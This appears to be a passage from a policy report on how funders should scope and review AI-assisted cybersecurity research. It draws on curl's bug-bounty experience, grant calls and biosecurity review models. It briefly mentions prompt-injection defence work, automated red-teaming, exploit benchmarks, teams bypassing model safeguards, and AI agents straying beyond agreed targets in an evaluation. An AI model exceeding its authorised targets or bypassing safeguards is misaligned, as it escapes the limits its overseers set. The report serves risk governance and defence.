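The example assumed that maintainers could fix 10 flaws a month, far more than many open source projects could promise. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, said in a February talk that the median project has one maintainer (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). His own project shows what happens to a better-staffed team when finding flaws becomes easy.

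#### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl transfers data over the internet, and phones, cars, televisions and servers all run it. Stenberg puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. From April 2019 the project offered a bug bounty, a cash reward for anyone who reported a real vulnerability. It paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a post on his blog daniel.haxx.se.

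The programme stopped on 31 January 2026. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people used AI to generate plausible but false reports. One report described an attack through a function that did not exist in curl, and included fake output from a debugging program. Stenberg blamed the rewards, which ran up to $10,000 when a false report took almost no effort to write. But Brockmeier quoted an audience member whose project had never paid a bounty and had seen reports rise by 600%.

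The false reports mostly disappeared within months, but the workload grew. By April, the share of real vulnerabilities was back to about 15 or 16%, and the number of reports had doubled again, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), daily.dev's summary of another of Stenberg's posts. On one Thursday in May, the team received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg's weekly email, 18 May 2026).

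Accurate reports take longer to handle than nonsense because a maintainer has to act on them. Stenberg described the steps on his blog that month: verifying the claim, judging how serious it is, writing a fix, working out when the flaw first appeared and drafting a public advisory. He was spending almost all his days on this, and his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

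In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Since 26 October they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that volunteers can help. The usual practice, coordinated disclosure, is to tell those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Stenberg conceded that the change gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but saw no way to avoid this. A shortage of people to fix flaws has therefore already led one major project to accept more exposure to attack.

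Ten days later, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reported that the team had confirmed 5, all low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs at all, and one had the issue backwards. Many of the reports suggested fixes, but most fixes still took human effort, and 11 bugs remained open when he wrote.

It is less clear that the backlog has harmed anyone. No emergency arose during the July pause, and no worried company bought a support contract, according to *What the bliss taught us* (2026) on the same blog. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but said it would surprise him if they had. He sells curl support and has an interest in more funding, but the number of confirmed flaws supports his account, with 81 for the year so far that autumn, according to his blog (daniel.haxx.se,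 2026).

#### The $12.5 million for open source security

AI companies have started to pay for some of the work their models create for open source maintainers. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of its security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers sort through security reports and fix the real problems.

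The $12.5 million is small for the task. Alpha-Omega's co-founder spoke of helping hundreds of thousands of projects, and spreading the money over even 100,000 would give each $125. AWS noted in its announcement that Anthropic had reported that a single model had found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open source software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said in the Foundation's press release that grants alone would not solve the problem, and he thought the managers' staff and existing programmes mattered too.

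Money also has to arrive in time. When curl's load peaked in May, Stenberg wanted companies to pay for more developers, but admitted it was a little late for that to help in the short term because the team was already overloaded. A new maintainer has to learn the code, usually from the people who are busy answering reports.

### What this means for a portfolio

Whether a discovery project is safe to fund can depend on how much money goes to repair, and a funder that assesses discovery projects one at a time will miss this. In the invented example, if maintainers can fix only 5 flaws a month, they fix 45 in nine months, and attackers use 22 of the remaining 55, more than twice as many as they would have used without the project. If the funder also pays for enough staff to double the pace, maintainers fix 90 and attackers use 4.

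Cosandal and colleagues model software as a queue in which new flaws keep appearing, defenders take time to find each one, and a repair team fixes them in turn. In their model, a fixed defence budget prevents the most attacks if it first pays for enough repair to keep up with new flaws, and the rest is split equally between faster discovery and faster repair. For example, if a hypothetical budget is 20 units and keeping up takes 4, repair gets 12 and discovery gets 8.

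The rule assumes that a unit of speed costs the same in both activities, and that defenders' discoveries never help attackers. Dual-use tools violate the second assumption, so repair probably deserves more funding than the model gives it. The model also gives a reason not to fund repair alone. In one of its numerical examples, AI speeds up attackers and defenders by the same factor, and discovery falls behind. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) likewise notes that breaches can rise even when both sides adopt AI equally, because the race between exploits and corrections gets faster.

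*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) supports spending on repair. It simulates 260 connected systems and speeds up discovery by as much as ten times. Once real findings arrive faster than staff can fix them, the backlog grows quickly, and serious flaws wait behind trivial ones because nobody has time to sort them. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, compared with 0.83 for weakening the links between systems and 0.62 for doing both. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which suggests that weakening the links can reduce risk more than faster repair in such networks.

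A funder should also pay for repair staff before a discovery tool starts finding flaws, and choose software whose maintainers want the help. It can favour discovery teams that do part of the repair work themselves. Stenberg asks reporters for a short explanation in their own words, a program that reproduces the flaw, and a proposed fix, which saves maintainers time even if it is imperfect.

Automated repair may eventually ease the shortage. In testing for a US government competition, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted and corrected 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The system still found more flaws than it corrected, and correcting 61% would not be enough in the invented example.

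### What the estimates cannot do

Although the arithmetic is exact, its inputs are guesses. The leak threshold in the example was 21%, but no reviewer can reliably tell a 15% chance of a leak from a 25% chance. Published models have the same problem. Faghani says most organisations cannot observe one of the main settings, which controls how much a backlog helps an attack spread. The simulation shows how risk might behave, but its scores shouldn't be read as forecasts.

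Experts can also misjudge what a new tool will find. In May 2026 somebody ran Anthropic's Mythos model on curl. It reported five vulnerabilities, but the maintainers confirmed only one, which was of low severity. Earlier AI tools had prompted between 200 and 300 corrections. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", although he warned that less examined projects would probably turn up many flaws. In September an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. An estimate based on the May result would have undervalued further searching, for both defenders and attackers.

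A funder can still learn something by trying a low, middle and high value for each guess. If the project reduces harm in nearly every combination, the exact numbers don't matter much. If the answer changes with one guess, such as the speed of repair, the funder knows to investigate that guess before deciding.

Counting flaws also does not show who is harmed. The four flaws that attackers use in the successful plan might be in hospital equipment, while the ten they would have used otherwise might have affected only online games. A large bank can install corrections overnight, but a small water company may have nobody to do it, so the same project can protect the bank and expose the water company. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), drawing on work by Rebecca Slayton, argues more generally that the balance between attack and defence depends on the cost of building a capable organisation, which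 falls unevenly. A funder should therefore make a separate estimate for the users who are slowest to install corrections, and give it more weight when those users run essential services.

Some machine learning weaknesses have no fix that operators can install. For example, researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, but no general fix is known. If *f* stays near zero, the calculation gives 40 flaws used instead of 10, and spending more on repairs doesn't change that. A project that studies such a weakness can still be worth funding if attackers already know the method, or if the result would persuade people not to use the system where a mistake could be dangerous. The funder then has to estimate how many operators would heed the warning, which is harder than estimating how many would install a fix.

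## Deciding what a call for proposals will and will not fund

A funder with hundreds of applications does not have time to estimate the balance between attackers and defenders for each one. A scope rule in the call for proposals takes less work because it rules out some projects before anyone writes them up. The rule works only if applicants and reviewers can tell what it covers.

Four funders set different limits on what they will fund. OpenAI launched its Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2023 to support defenders. The AI Safety Fund requested research on AI in cybersecurity in its *RFP* (2024). Foresight Institute, a US non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies, issued a *Request for Proposals*. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) is a general call for ideas that the agency's specific programmes do not cover.

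| Call | Rule on attack research | What it lets through | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excludes "offensive-security projects" | Finding and patching flaws, trapping intruders, analysing malware | Whatever OpenAI considers offensive |
| AI Safety Fund | Invites tests of attack ability | Benchmarks, and studies of how much models help human attackers | Work on older or narrower systems, such as an email filter |
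| Foresight Institute | Invites AI tools for finding vulnerabilities and red-teaming | Attack tools with a protective purpose | Subjects outside security; nothing on grounds of misuse |
| DARPA | Neither names nor excludes offensive work | Any major advance, including classified work | Small improvements, and classified work by teams without secure facilities |

### Whether DARPA still asks for offensive work

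DARPA's call *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025) had a section headed "Offensive and Defensive Cyber Security and Privacy". DARPA closed that call on 24 June 2026 and sent new applicants to its replacement, where the matching section is called "Inherent Security and Privacy". The replacement's original text, dated 22 June, does not use the word "offensive".

In the new call, DARPA seeks "an asymmetric advantage in cyberspace", which could mean attack as well as defence. It also accepts ideas outside the listed themes if they promise a decisive advantage for the United States and its allies. Applicants could therefore still propose offensive work, although the call no longer explicitly asks for it. DARPA amended the call twice in September, so applicants should check the current version. DARPA may seek offensive work through its other programmes, so the removal of the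 explicit request from this call is little evidence about the agency as a whole.

DARPA manages dual-use risk more by containing sensitive work than by limiting what it funds. Teams that expect to do classified work must submit a security plan covering their buildings, networks and cleared staff. DARPA alone decides whether a project counts as fundamental research, the kind scientists normally publish, and it can restrict publication of anything else. As a result, few universities can take part in the most sensitive work, and outside researchers cannot check withheld results.

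### Excluding all offensive work

OpenAI's exclusion is one sentence long, and a reviewer needs no special training to apply it to an obvious case. That suited a $1 million programme that awarded money in increments of $10,000. By March 2025, OpenAI had reviewed more than a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). A full misuse review of every application could have cost more than some of the grants.

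The rule against offensive projects is much less clear for work that both defenders and attackers can use. The 2023 call, for example, suggested projects that "identify security issues in source code". In July 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* still excluded offensive projects without defining "offensive". It asked applicants to describe their team, plans, data, models and budget, but not how someone might misuse the results.

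OpenAI's own awards show how flexible the term is. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes an MIT team that was automating red-teaming with a language model that plans a step, carries it out and reports back. The team was also studying how AI agents perform in capture-the-flag contests, in which players look for vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. Most security specialists would call both kinds of work offensive. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* describes the 28 projects as covering offensive and defensive measures, though its examples are mainly defensive. OpenAI seems to have interpreted its rule narrowly, which was sensible, but future applicants cannot learn that from the call.

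Reading the rule literally would have done more damage. OpenAI also funded David Wagner's laboratory at Berkeley to defend language models against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. If the rule had barred new attacks, Wagner's group would have had to test its defences against old ones, and the results would have overstated how well the defences worked.

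The other weakness is that a team can rename its exploit generator a "patch verification tool" without changing the code. The exclusion then penalises applicants who describe their work frankly, and the funder knows less about the projects it accepts. It is hard to say how often this happens, because neither of OpenAI's updates gives the number of applications the company rejected as offensive.

OpenAI's sharing rule makes a mislabelled project more dangerous. The programme expects grantees to license or distribute their work for the greatest public benefit, and prioritises applicants with a clear plan for doing so. An attack tool that gets past the exclusion is likely to become public. A flat exclusion still makes sense for a funder with nobody able to review misuse, provided the funder defines what it excludes and allows attacks that test a grantee's own defence.

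### Funding any attack research with a defensive aim

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) supports the opposite approach. It argues that attacks by AI agents are inevitable, because agents could find and exploit flaws at scale, while older tools only apply fixed rules to known flaws. It concludes that defenders should develop offensive skills to anticipate attacks. The paper also criticizes most AI developers for avoiding anything offensive, but that claim is hard to reconcile with how well the leading models now perform in AISI's attack tests.

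The paper makes a good case for studying attacks, but this doesn't mean that every attack tool helps defenders more than attackers. In the invented search tool example, a well-intentioned project with no repair staff would have made the public worse off.

Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) sets five criteria for judging proposals: effect on existential risk from AI, feasibility within a short time, fit with the programme, the team's ability, and high-risk, high-reward potential. None of them mentions misuse. Technical advisers could still turn down a dangerous proposal, but the guidelines contain no instruction to look for one.

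This openness has led to useful grants that a strict exclusion would have ruled out. Foresight Institute funded realistic capture-the-flag tests of language models' hacking ability. It also lists a project on using cryptography to protect AI systems, whose researchers promised to show new attacks on many existing schemes.

Any applicant can state a defensive aim, so requiring one excludes almost nobody and leaves all the screening to reviewers. Foresight's call also favours tools for critical infrastructure, where repairs are slow and a leaked tool could therefore do more harm than almost anywhere else.

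Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call, which closed on 31 October 2026, no longer has security as a main subject. It requires grantees to open-source their code, data and outputs. If a funder with this requirement also invited proposals to build vulnerability finders, its grantees would have to make those tools available to attackers.

### Choices in between

#### Paying for measurement but not for training

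The AI Safety Fund's call focuses on measuring what models can do. The fund invited benchmarks that test whether models can exploit new flaws, automate a chain of attack steps or adapt existing exploits. It also invited uplift studies that compare people using a model with people who have only ordinary tools, internet access or an expert coach. A funder needs this kind of evidence for its estimates.

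Researchers can often take these measurements without touching a live system. ExploitBench, for example, tests models on an outdated copy of V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, inside an isolated sandbox. According to the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 18 bugs to run any code it chose, while GPT-5.5 did so only once.

The AI Safety Fund also asked applicants how they would recognise and handle security-sensitive findings, including unexpected ones. Neither OpenAI's call nor Foresight's did. But the Fund did not rule out training, and its topics were only examples, so an applicant could have proposed to train a stronger attacker in order to measure it. A funder that wants only measurement has to explicitly exclude capability training, and should also exclude scaffolding that makes an existing model a better attacker.

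#### Requiring a defence or a repair plan

A funder can require anyone who looks for new flaws to help fix them too. OpenAI took a step toward this in 2025, when it made detecting and patching vulnerabilities a single priority. The requirement excludes teams that would add to a maintainer's backlog and leave. It does little good unless the maintainer agrees, because even well-meaning people can overwhelm maintainers with reports, as happened to curl's developers.

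If applied too strictly, it would also exclude research on weaknesses that have no general fix. For such research, the funder could accept a plan to warn operators instead.

#### Limiting the targets

A rule that grantees may attack only their own systems, or systems whose owners have agreed, protects outsiders while the research is running. It is easy to explain and audit. But it does little to protect them afterwards, because a team can attack its own copy of an open source program and produce an exploit that works against everyone else's. Agents can also stray beyond an agreed target, as they did in AISI's evaluation, so the rule needs to require network isolation as well as permission.

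#### Sending sensitive work elsewhere

Few foundations can run a secure facility, but they can pass a proposal to an institution that has one. The AI Safety Fund asked applicants whether it could share strong proposals with other funders to find them more money. A foundation could use the same permission to find a safer host. The drawback is that a few well-equipped institutions would end up with most of the sensitive work, and a talented small team might lose control of its idea.

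### A model scope clause

None of these choices is enough alone. A grantee could respect a target limit and still release a dangerous tool, or have a repair plan and still let an agent reach the internet. The proposed wording below therefore combines the choices, though no funder has tested it.

> This call funds research that protects machine learning systems from attack, or uses machine learning to protect other computer systems. We judge a project by what it will produce, whether or not the applicant calls it offensive. Applicants may build or run an attack if they name the defence or measurement that needs it and explain why existing attacks are not enough. They may attack only systems that they own or whose owners have agreed in writing, and they must isolate those systems from all others. We fund tests of what existing models and tools can do, but not training, scaffolding or other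 software whose main result would be a stronger ability to attack than the public can already obtain. Applicants who expect to find new vulnerabilities must include a budget for fixing them and written agreement from the people who will do so. If no fix exists, they must explain whom they will warn and what those people can do. If the work needs stronger security than applicants have, they must name an institution that can host it. With their permission, we may help them find one. We expect applicants to share results openly, but they may propose limits and give their reasons.

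The opening paragraph is meant to make relabelling pointless. The second item will cause the most arguments, because "main result" leaves room for judgement. A funder can narrow that phrase, like "substantial risk", by stating a reference point in the call and updating it each time the call reopens.

The clause takes more work to apply than OpenAI's single sentence. Someone has to read each proposal to judge what it will produce, and honest applicants have to gather letters from maintainers and system owners. A funder giving $10,000 grants could shorten the clause to the second and fourth items and decline any proposal that raises doubts.

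### Three sample proposals

The proposals in this table are invented.

| Proposal | Flat exclusion | Any defensive aim | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory will build a prompt-injection filter for an email assistant, and a new attack to test it. | Out, if read literally | In | In |
| A start-up will sell "patch prioritisation" software that scans code used by water companies and writes an exploit for every flaw it finds. | Probably in, thanks to its label | In | Out as written |
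| A university will measure how much a model helps beginners attack a replica of a water plant's controls, using the campus network. | Out | In | In, if a secure institution hosts the replica |

The laboratory's attack is meant to test a named defence, the filter, which is the project's main result. The team will run the attack on its own copy of the assistant. If the attack also works on commercial assistants, the team has found new vulnerabilities and needs a plan for telling the companies that make those assistants. The funder should ask for this plan before the project starts, because an attack on one language model often works on others.

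The start-up fails on the second and third items. Its software would write exploits that the public cannot already obtain, and no maintainer has agreed to receive the findings. The team could instead propose a program that shows a flaw is real by crashing the software, without taking control of it. The team would also need the maintainers of a short list of libraries to agree to receive the findings, and a budget to pay them for their time. That version might be nearly as useful to the water companies and much less useful to an attacker.

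The university wants to measure uplift, which the clause allows. The proposal's weak point is its use of the campus network, where an agent or a careless participant could reach other machines. A national laboratory with an isolated test facility could host the replica instead. The study would also teach its volunteers something about attacking industrial equipment, so the university should explain how it will choose them.

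### Projects that no call covers

Some projects fit no call, however well the clauses are written. The Paris Peace Forum and its partner CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, consulted researchers and funders in ten countries about this problem. Researchers told them that calls tend to cover either AI development or cybersecurity operations, and that reviewers often lack expertise in one of the two. Funders had judged some work too applied for a research grant and too immature for a deployment grant. Some researchers had reshaped their programmes to suit the available calls instead of the gaps they considered most serious.

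Respondents also described five things missing from the field:

- a shared way of modelling threats;
- tests that other teams can reproduce;
- access to leading models that does not depend on a developer's goodwill;
- enough computing power for realistic tests;
- careers for people who know both machine learning and security.

A call can help with the first two problems by asking applicants to use a common threat model and to budget for another team to repeat their tests. Careful drafting of the call is not enough to solve the others. The paper quotes its respondents anonymously and doesn't report how many described each problem, so it shows that the problems exist but not how common they are.

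The Forum proposes a research roadmap that funders and researchers would agree on, with a first version planned for its November 2026 meeting. It also wants funders to develop faster, more consistent ways to judge interdisciplinary projects, and to extend research capacity beyond the few countries that now have it. Funders would coordinate rather than pool their money, since each would keep its own mandate.

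Keeping funders separate has some advantages. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its research fund had committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months, and its grantees suddenly lost their support. The AI Safety Fund, which pools funders' money, was disrupted less severely when the institute managing it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* came out that December, nearly eleven months after the deadline for cybersecurity proposals. It named 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals on several subjects, and three have titles that clearly concern cybersecurity. One of these pairs a study of how much AI helps people with an "ICS" benchmark; ICS usually stands for industrial control systems.

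A roadmap may also change research less than its supporters hope. The Paris Peace Forum cites 2026 research which found that themed calls shift the direction of research only gradually, and about as much as unthemed funding does. A scope clause is more likely to stop a few bad projects and improve the design of others than to redirect the field.

The Forum also describes experiments in other fields, such as treating wide disagreement among reviewers as a sign of an original idea. That may work when the risk is scientific, but if reviewers disagree about whether a tool is dangerous, the funder should investigate before paying for it.

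None of the Forum's three proposals specifies which attack research funders should refuse. If one funder rejects a project, the applicant can take it to another with looser rules. Funders could agree on minimum restrictions, such as no release of exploit-writing models without testing and no attacks on systems without the owner's permission, and each decide the rest of their scope separately. A single detailed clause for all funders would be riskier, because a mistake in it could leave a useful project with nowhere else to apply.

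## Reviewing proposals for misuse risk

A scope clause keeps out projects that a funder would never support. Some of the remaining projects could still do serious harm in the wrong hands, and the funder has to find them without delaying all the others. A dual-use review assesses how people could misuse a project or its results, and keeps that judgement apart from scientific merit. It can run in six steps:

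1. The applicant submits a short statement on misuse with the proposal.
2. A member of staff screens every proposal in a few minutes.
3. Reviewers with security knowledge examine the few that need it.
4. The applicant writes a plan to reduce the risks they find.
5. The funder decides.
6. The funder records its reasons and when it will look again.

### What to take from biology

The closest model comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) is a pledge for organisations that pay for life sciences research. Members promise to do five things:

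- review proposals for the risk of accidents and deliberate misuse before funding them;
- check afterwards whether the researchers follow good practice;
- write a plan for carrying out the pledge;
- put a named person or team in charge of the reviews;
- share their methods with other funders.

The pledge is voluntary and carries no penalty. It suggests stronger measures, such as site inspections and the right to suspend a grant, only as examples. NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* (2025) described "a growing coalition" of funders, but NTI's project page, *International Bio Funders Compact*, lists only the three organisations that signed at the launch in June 2024. The Compact is therefore more useful as a template than as evidence that funders will adopt such reviews.

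NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* gives a procedure for keeping the first promise. After merit review, the funder quickly screens the shortlisted proposals for risk, assesses any that are flagged in detail, and agrees safeguards with the applicants it still wants to fund.

A security funder can keep most of this structure but has to change the questions. The screen's first question is whether the research takes place entirely on computers. If so, NTI refers the funder to other guidelines because its guidance for such work is unfinished. Nearly every machine learning security proposal would exit the screen there, much as it would under the computational exemption in the 2026 US biology policy. The right-hand column below is a proposed adaptation.

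| Step | NTI's question for biology | Question for machine learning security |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Does the work take place entirely on computers? | Drop this question. |
| Screen | Does it involve a pathogen known to cause epidemics? | Will anyone look for unknown flaws in software or models that other people use? |
| Screen | Will it make a biological agent more harmful? | Will anyone build, train or equip a system that attacks? |
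| Screen | Does it involve an agent of unknown risk? | Will an AI agent or a self-spreading program run during the work? |
| Detailed | How safe is the laboratory, and what is its record? | Is the test network isolated, and who can copy the code and trained models? |
| Detailed | Will substantial health benefits arrive soon and reach people fairly? | Who will install the fixes, and how long will the slowest users need? |
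| Detailed | Could a safer method produce the same knowledge? | Could defenders get the same protection from exploits that are already public? |

### The applicant's statement

Funders disagree about which applicants should have to write a misuse assessment. Germany's main research funder, the DFG, tells all applicants to check their projects for misuse, but requires a written account of risks, benefits and safeguards only from those who see a direct danger. This spares most applicants the paperwork, but it relies on applicants to report dangers in their own projects when they have the most to lose by doing so.

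Stanford University's institute for AI research releases grant money only after researchers complete an Ethics and Society Review. All of them must write a statement describing what could go wrong, whom it could hurt and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines then comments and asks for changes. According to Stanford HAI (2024), the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals by November 2024, and deliberate misuse had come up in 61% of the institute's projects. Most of these projects had nothing to do with cyber attack. If a funder asks only whether misuse is possible, most applicants will therefore answer "yes", and their answers won't help the funder choose which proposals to examine.

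Writing the statement can still make researchers notice a risk they had missed. One Stanford team planned a program to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised from the examples on the form that somebody could use it to design poisons. The team promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor users. The panel wanted more, and the researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, who had no adequate guidance to offer. The researchers went back to the panel, which began developing its own guidance. The people who run the review chose this example, and they don't compare reviewed projects with unreviewed ones, so it is weak evidence that such reviews reduce harm.

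For security research, a one-page statement could answer five questions:

- What code, trained models or lists of flaws will exist at the end that do not exist now?
- What could an attacker do with them that free tools do not already allow?
- What changes if someone replaces the AI model in the tool with a better one?
- What will the team do to prevent misuse, who will do it, and what will it cost?
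- What risk will remain?

The question about replacing the model addresses a problem described in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026). Anyone can later connect an agent's scaffolding to a stronger model, which may bypass safeguards that worked on the old one. The question about remaining risk is adapted from a requirement at USENIX Security, a leading conference, that authors list their countermeasures or name the risks they have not addressed.

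#### What 54 papers reported

Researchers in this field often acknowledge a danger in their papers but do little there to address it. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) studied papers that present autonomous attacking agents built on language models. The current version covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. They found 35 through a database search and 19 by tracing citations to two early papers. The sample excludes benchmarks, tests of model ability and programs that only generate exploits.

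The pair scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it mentioned misuse, described safeguards or released its code. They took these points from the Menlo Report, a 2012 set of US ethical principles for computer research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe did the main scoring. Two language models scored the papers separately, and both researchers settled the disagreements.

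One review found that 31 of 54 papers (57%) noted that others could misuse the work, while only 8 (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. A countermeasure counted as concrete if the researchers had disclosed a flaw to those who could fix it, restricted access to their tool for security reasons, or given defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. Counting general advice, such as keeping systems up to date, raises the share of papers with a countermeasure to 33%.

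By contrast, 91% of the papers described some protection for the experiment, such as an isolated network or a person who approves each command. These measures prevent accidents during the research but don't stop someone from downloading the agent afterwards and misusing it. Half the papers came with public code or attack instructions. Nine teams bypassed a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer.

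Papers that recognised misuse were much more likely than the others to offer at least general advice (52% against 9%). They also reported concrete countermeasures more often (23% against 4%), but because there were so few papers, this second difference could be due to chance.

The study measures what researchers wrote, and Happe and Cito treat a missing item as a gap in reporting, not as proof of misconduct. A team may have warned a company privately without saying so in its paper. Happe and Cito also build such agents, and one of the early papers they started from was their own. They therefore have expertise and a stake in how people judge the field, though they have published their scoring rules for others to check.

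A sample of published papers can show even less about funding review, because it contains no projects that a funder refused and the study did not record which teams had gone through a misuse review. Testing whether review works would require comparing similar proposals with and without one and following them through to publication. The results do support a modest change to the application form. A funder should ask for a specific countermeasure, with a person and a budget assigned to it, and not accept a mere acknowledgement that misuse is possible.

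#### Sensitive details in the application

An application can itself be dangerous if it describes an unfixed flaw or includes working attack code. Reviewers may need such details to judge whether an attack is new. But any copy sent to a reviewer could leak, and an attacker who broke into the funder's application system would find details of many attacks in one place.

The funder can ask applicants who have found a flaw to leave the method for exploiting it out of the main proposal and give only the type of flaw, how serious it is and whom they have told. If reviewers need more detail to decide, the applicant can show it to them on a call or send an encrypted annex to named people who agree to delete it. Reviewers should not paste any of this into an AI service that the funder has not approved. If an applicant has told nobody who could fix the flaw, the funder should ask them to report it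 immediately, because the funding decision may be months away.

### Screening every proposal

A programme officer can do the screening. *Risky Business*, an NTI article for funders, estimates that NTI's own screen takes minutes and says that users need not be biosecurity experts. A "yes" to any of the screening questions in the table leads to a detailed review. When in doubt, the officer should answer "yes", because a wrong "no" ends the inquiry. An occasional check of randomly chosen "no" answers, as under the US biology policy, would show whether officers or applicants are missing risks.

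The funder must also decide whether to review risk before or after merit. NTI's guidance puts the whole risk review after merit review, although its article recommends the rapid screen for all proposals. Similarly, Stanford's ethics panel receives only the grants that merit reviewers have recommended, according to CASBS, the university's centre for behavioural sciences. Reviewing risk second saves work on proposals that would have failed anyway. But by then the merit reviewers have already received any sensitive material, and a panel that has just ranked a project first may be reluctant to lose it.

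To illustrate the difference in review time, suppose a funder receives 200 proposals and shortlists 20. Screening takes ten minutes per proposal, one proposal in five needs a detailed review, and each detailed review takes two working days.

| Timing | Screening | Detailed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before merit review | 33 hours | 40 reviews, 80 days |
| Everything after merit review | 3 hours | 4 reviews, 8 days |
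| Screen before, detailed review after | 33 hours | 4 reviews, 8 days |

The mixed arrangement takes about 30 more hours than waiting, but it lets the funder remove dangerous details before outsiders read them and gives applicants time to change their plans. The extra time is probably worth it for security research. A funder with thousands of applications and little sensitive material could reasonably wait.

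### Who should do the detailed review

| Reviewer | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Programme staff | Quick; know the call and the applicants | May have encouraged the proposal; may be unable to judge an exploit |
| Outside security experts | Can tell a new attack from an old one | Scarce; may compete with the applicant |
| University ethics board | Already exists; independent of the funder | Set up to protect people who take part in research |
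| Specialised board | Gains experience with misuse | Expensive; may see few cases |

Ordinary ethics boards would miss most of this work because a project can build a dangerous agent on an isolated network without needing ethics review. Of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's study, 44 involved no human participants or outside targets that would normally call for review. Only one of the other ten mentioned an ethics screening.

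Happe and colleagues suggest that institutions could set up dedicated review boards to judge whether a new security model would spread dangerous abilities, an idea they take from the oversight of dangerous biology. In their example, researchers would keep a model that can sabotage critical infrastructure isolated during testing and would not publish it openly. The boards would act before publication, but a funder would need an opinion earlier, before it has paid for the model.

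They also doubt how far the biological comparison holds, because using and copying attack tools costs much less than setting up a laboratory. A minor improvement with no scientific novelty can be alarming if it makes attacks cheaper, and a board that looks only for breakthroughs would overlook it. The proposal is a few sentences long and doesn't specify who would sit on the boards or what would trigger a review.

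Germany has specialised committees that review risky research in all subjects. They discussed 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, according to the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences. That is about 16 a year nationwide, so a committee at a single university may see too few cases to become good at judging them. The low number could mean that dangerous projects are rare or that researchers seldom report them. For cases beyond a committee's expertise, the Leopoldina can appoint a temporary group of specialists, according to its joint report with the DFG.

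A small foundation could do something similar by paying two outside experts to review each flagged proposal, one who knows how to attack systems and one who defends them, such as a software maintainer or a hospital's head of security. A staff member who did not solicit the proposal would run the review. Several funders could share a list of experts, which would give the reviewers more practice and make it easier to avoid choosing an applicant's rivals. Stanford HAI suggested that the US National Science Foundation take the cheaper option of adding one or two suitable people to the existing merit panel. That saves a meeting, but the new members may find it hard to oppose a project that everyone else likes.

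### From mitigation plan to decision

Reviewers doing the detailed assessment first apply the outcome-based test from the comparison with biology, then estimate whether defenders or attackers would gain more. If the project still looks worthwhile, the applicant writes a plan that addresses each risk the reviewers found. The plan should separate measures that protect the experiment from measures that protect everyone else, because applicants often offer only the first kind. For example, Happe and colleagues note that requiring human approval helps an honest user avoid accidents but doesn't stop a criminal, who can simply approve the attack.

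NTI also wants applicants to explain how they would pause and tell the funder if they found something unexpectedly dangerous. If an institution can't afford safeguards, NTI suggests that the funder consider paying for them. This matters for small security teams, which may have a good idea but poor server security. If nobody can reduce a critical risk, NTI advises against going ahead.

#### Score or veto

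Some funders may prefer to include misuse risk in the merit score, which lets reviewers express degrees of concern and compare projects. But high marks elsewhere can hide a serious danger. Suppose a project gets 9 out of 10 each for originality, feasibility and team, but 2 for safety. Its average is 7.25, so it passes if the funder accepts anything above 7.

According to NTI, work that could cause widespread harm should proceed only if the applicant can carry it out safely, has minimised the remaining risk, can expect substantial public benefit soon, and has no safer way to achieve the same end. A project that fails any one of these conditions should not receive funding, however good the science.

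A veto can make reviewers too cautious, since people may blame them for a tool that causes harm but will rarely hear about a defence that nobody built. The DFG and the Leopoldina warn that leaving research undone can also be an ethical problem, for example when doing so blocks protective measures. The best compromise is probably to tie the veto to a few written conditions and require reviewers to say which condition the project fails and what change would satisfy it. The programme officer who backs the project could not overrule them, but the head of the organisation could, though only in writing.

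#### The record

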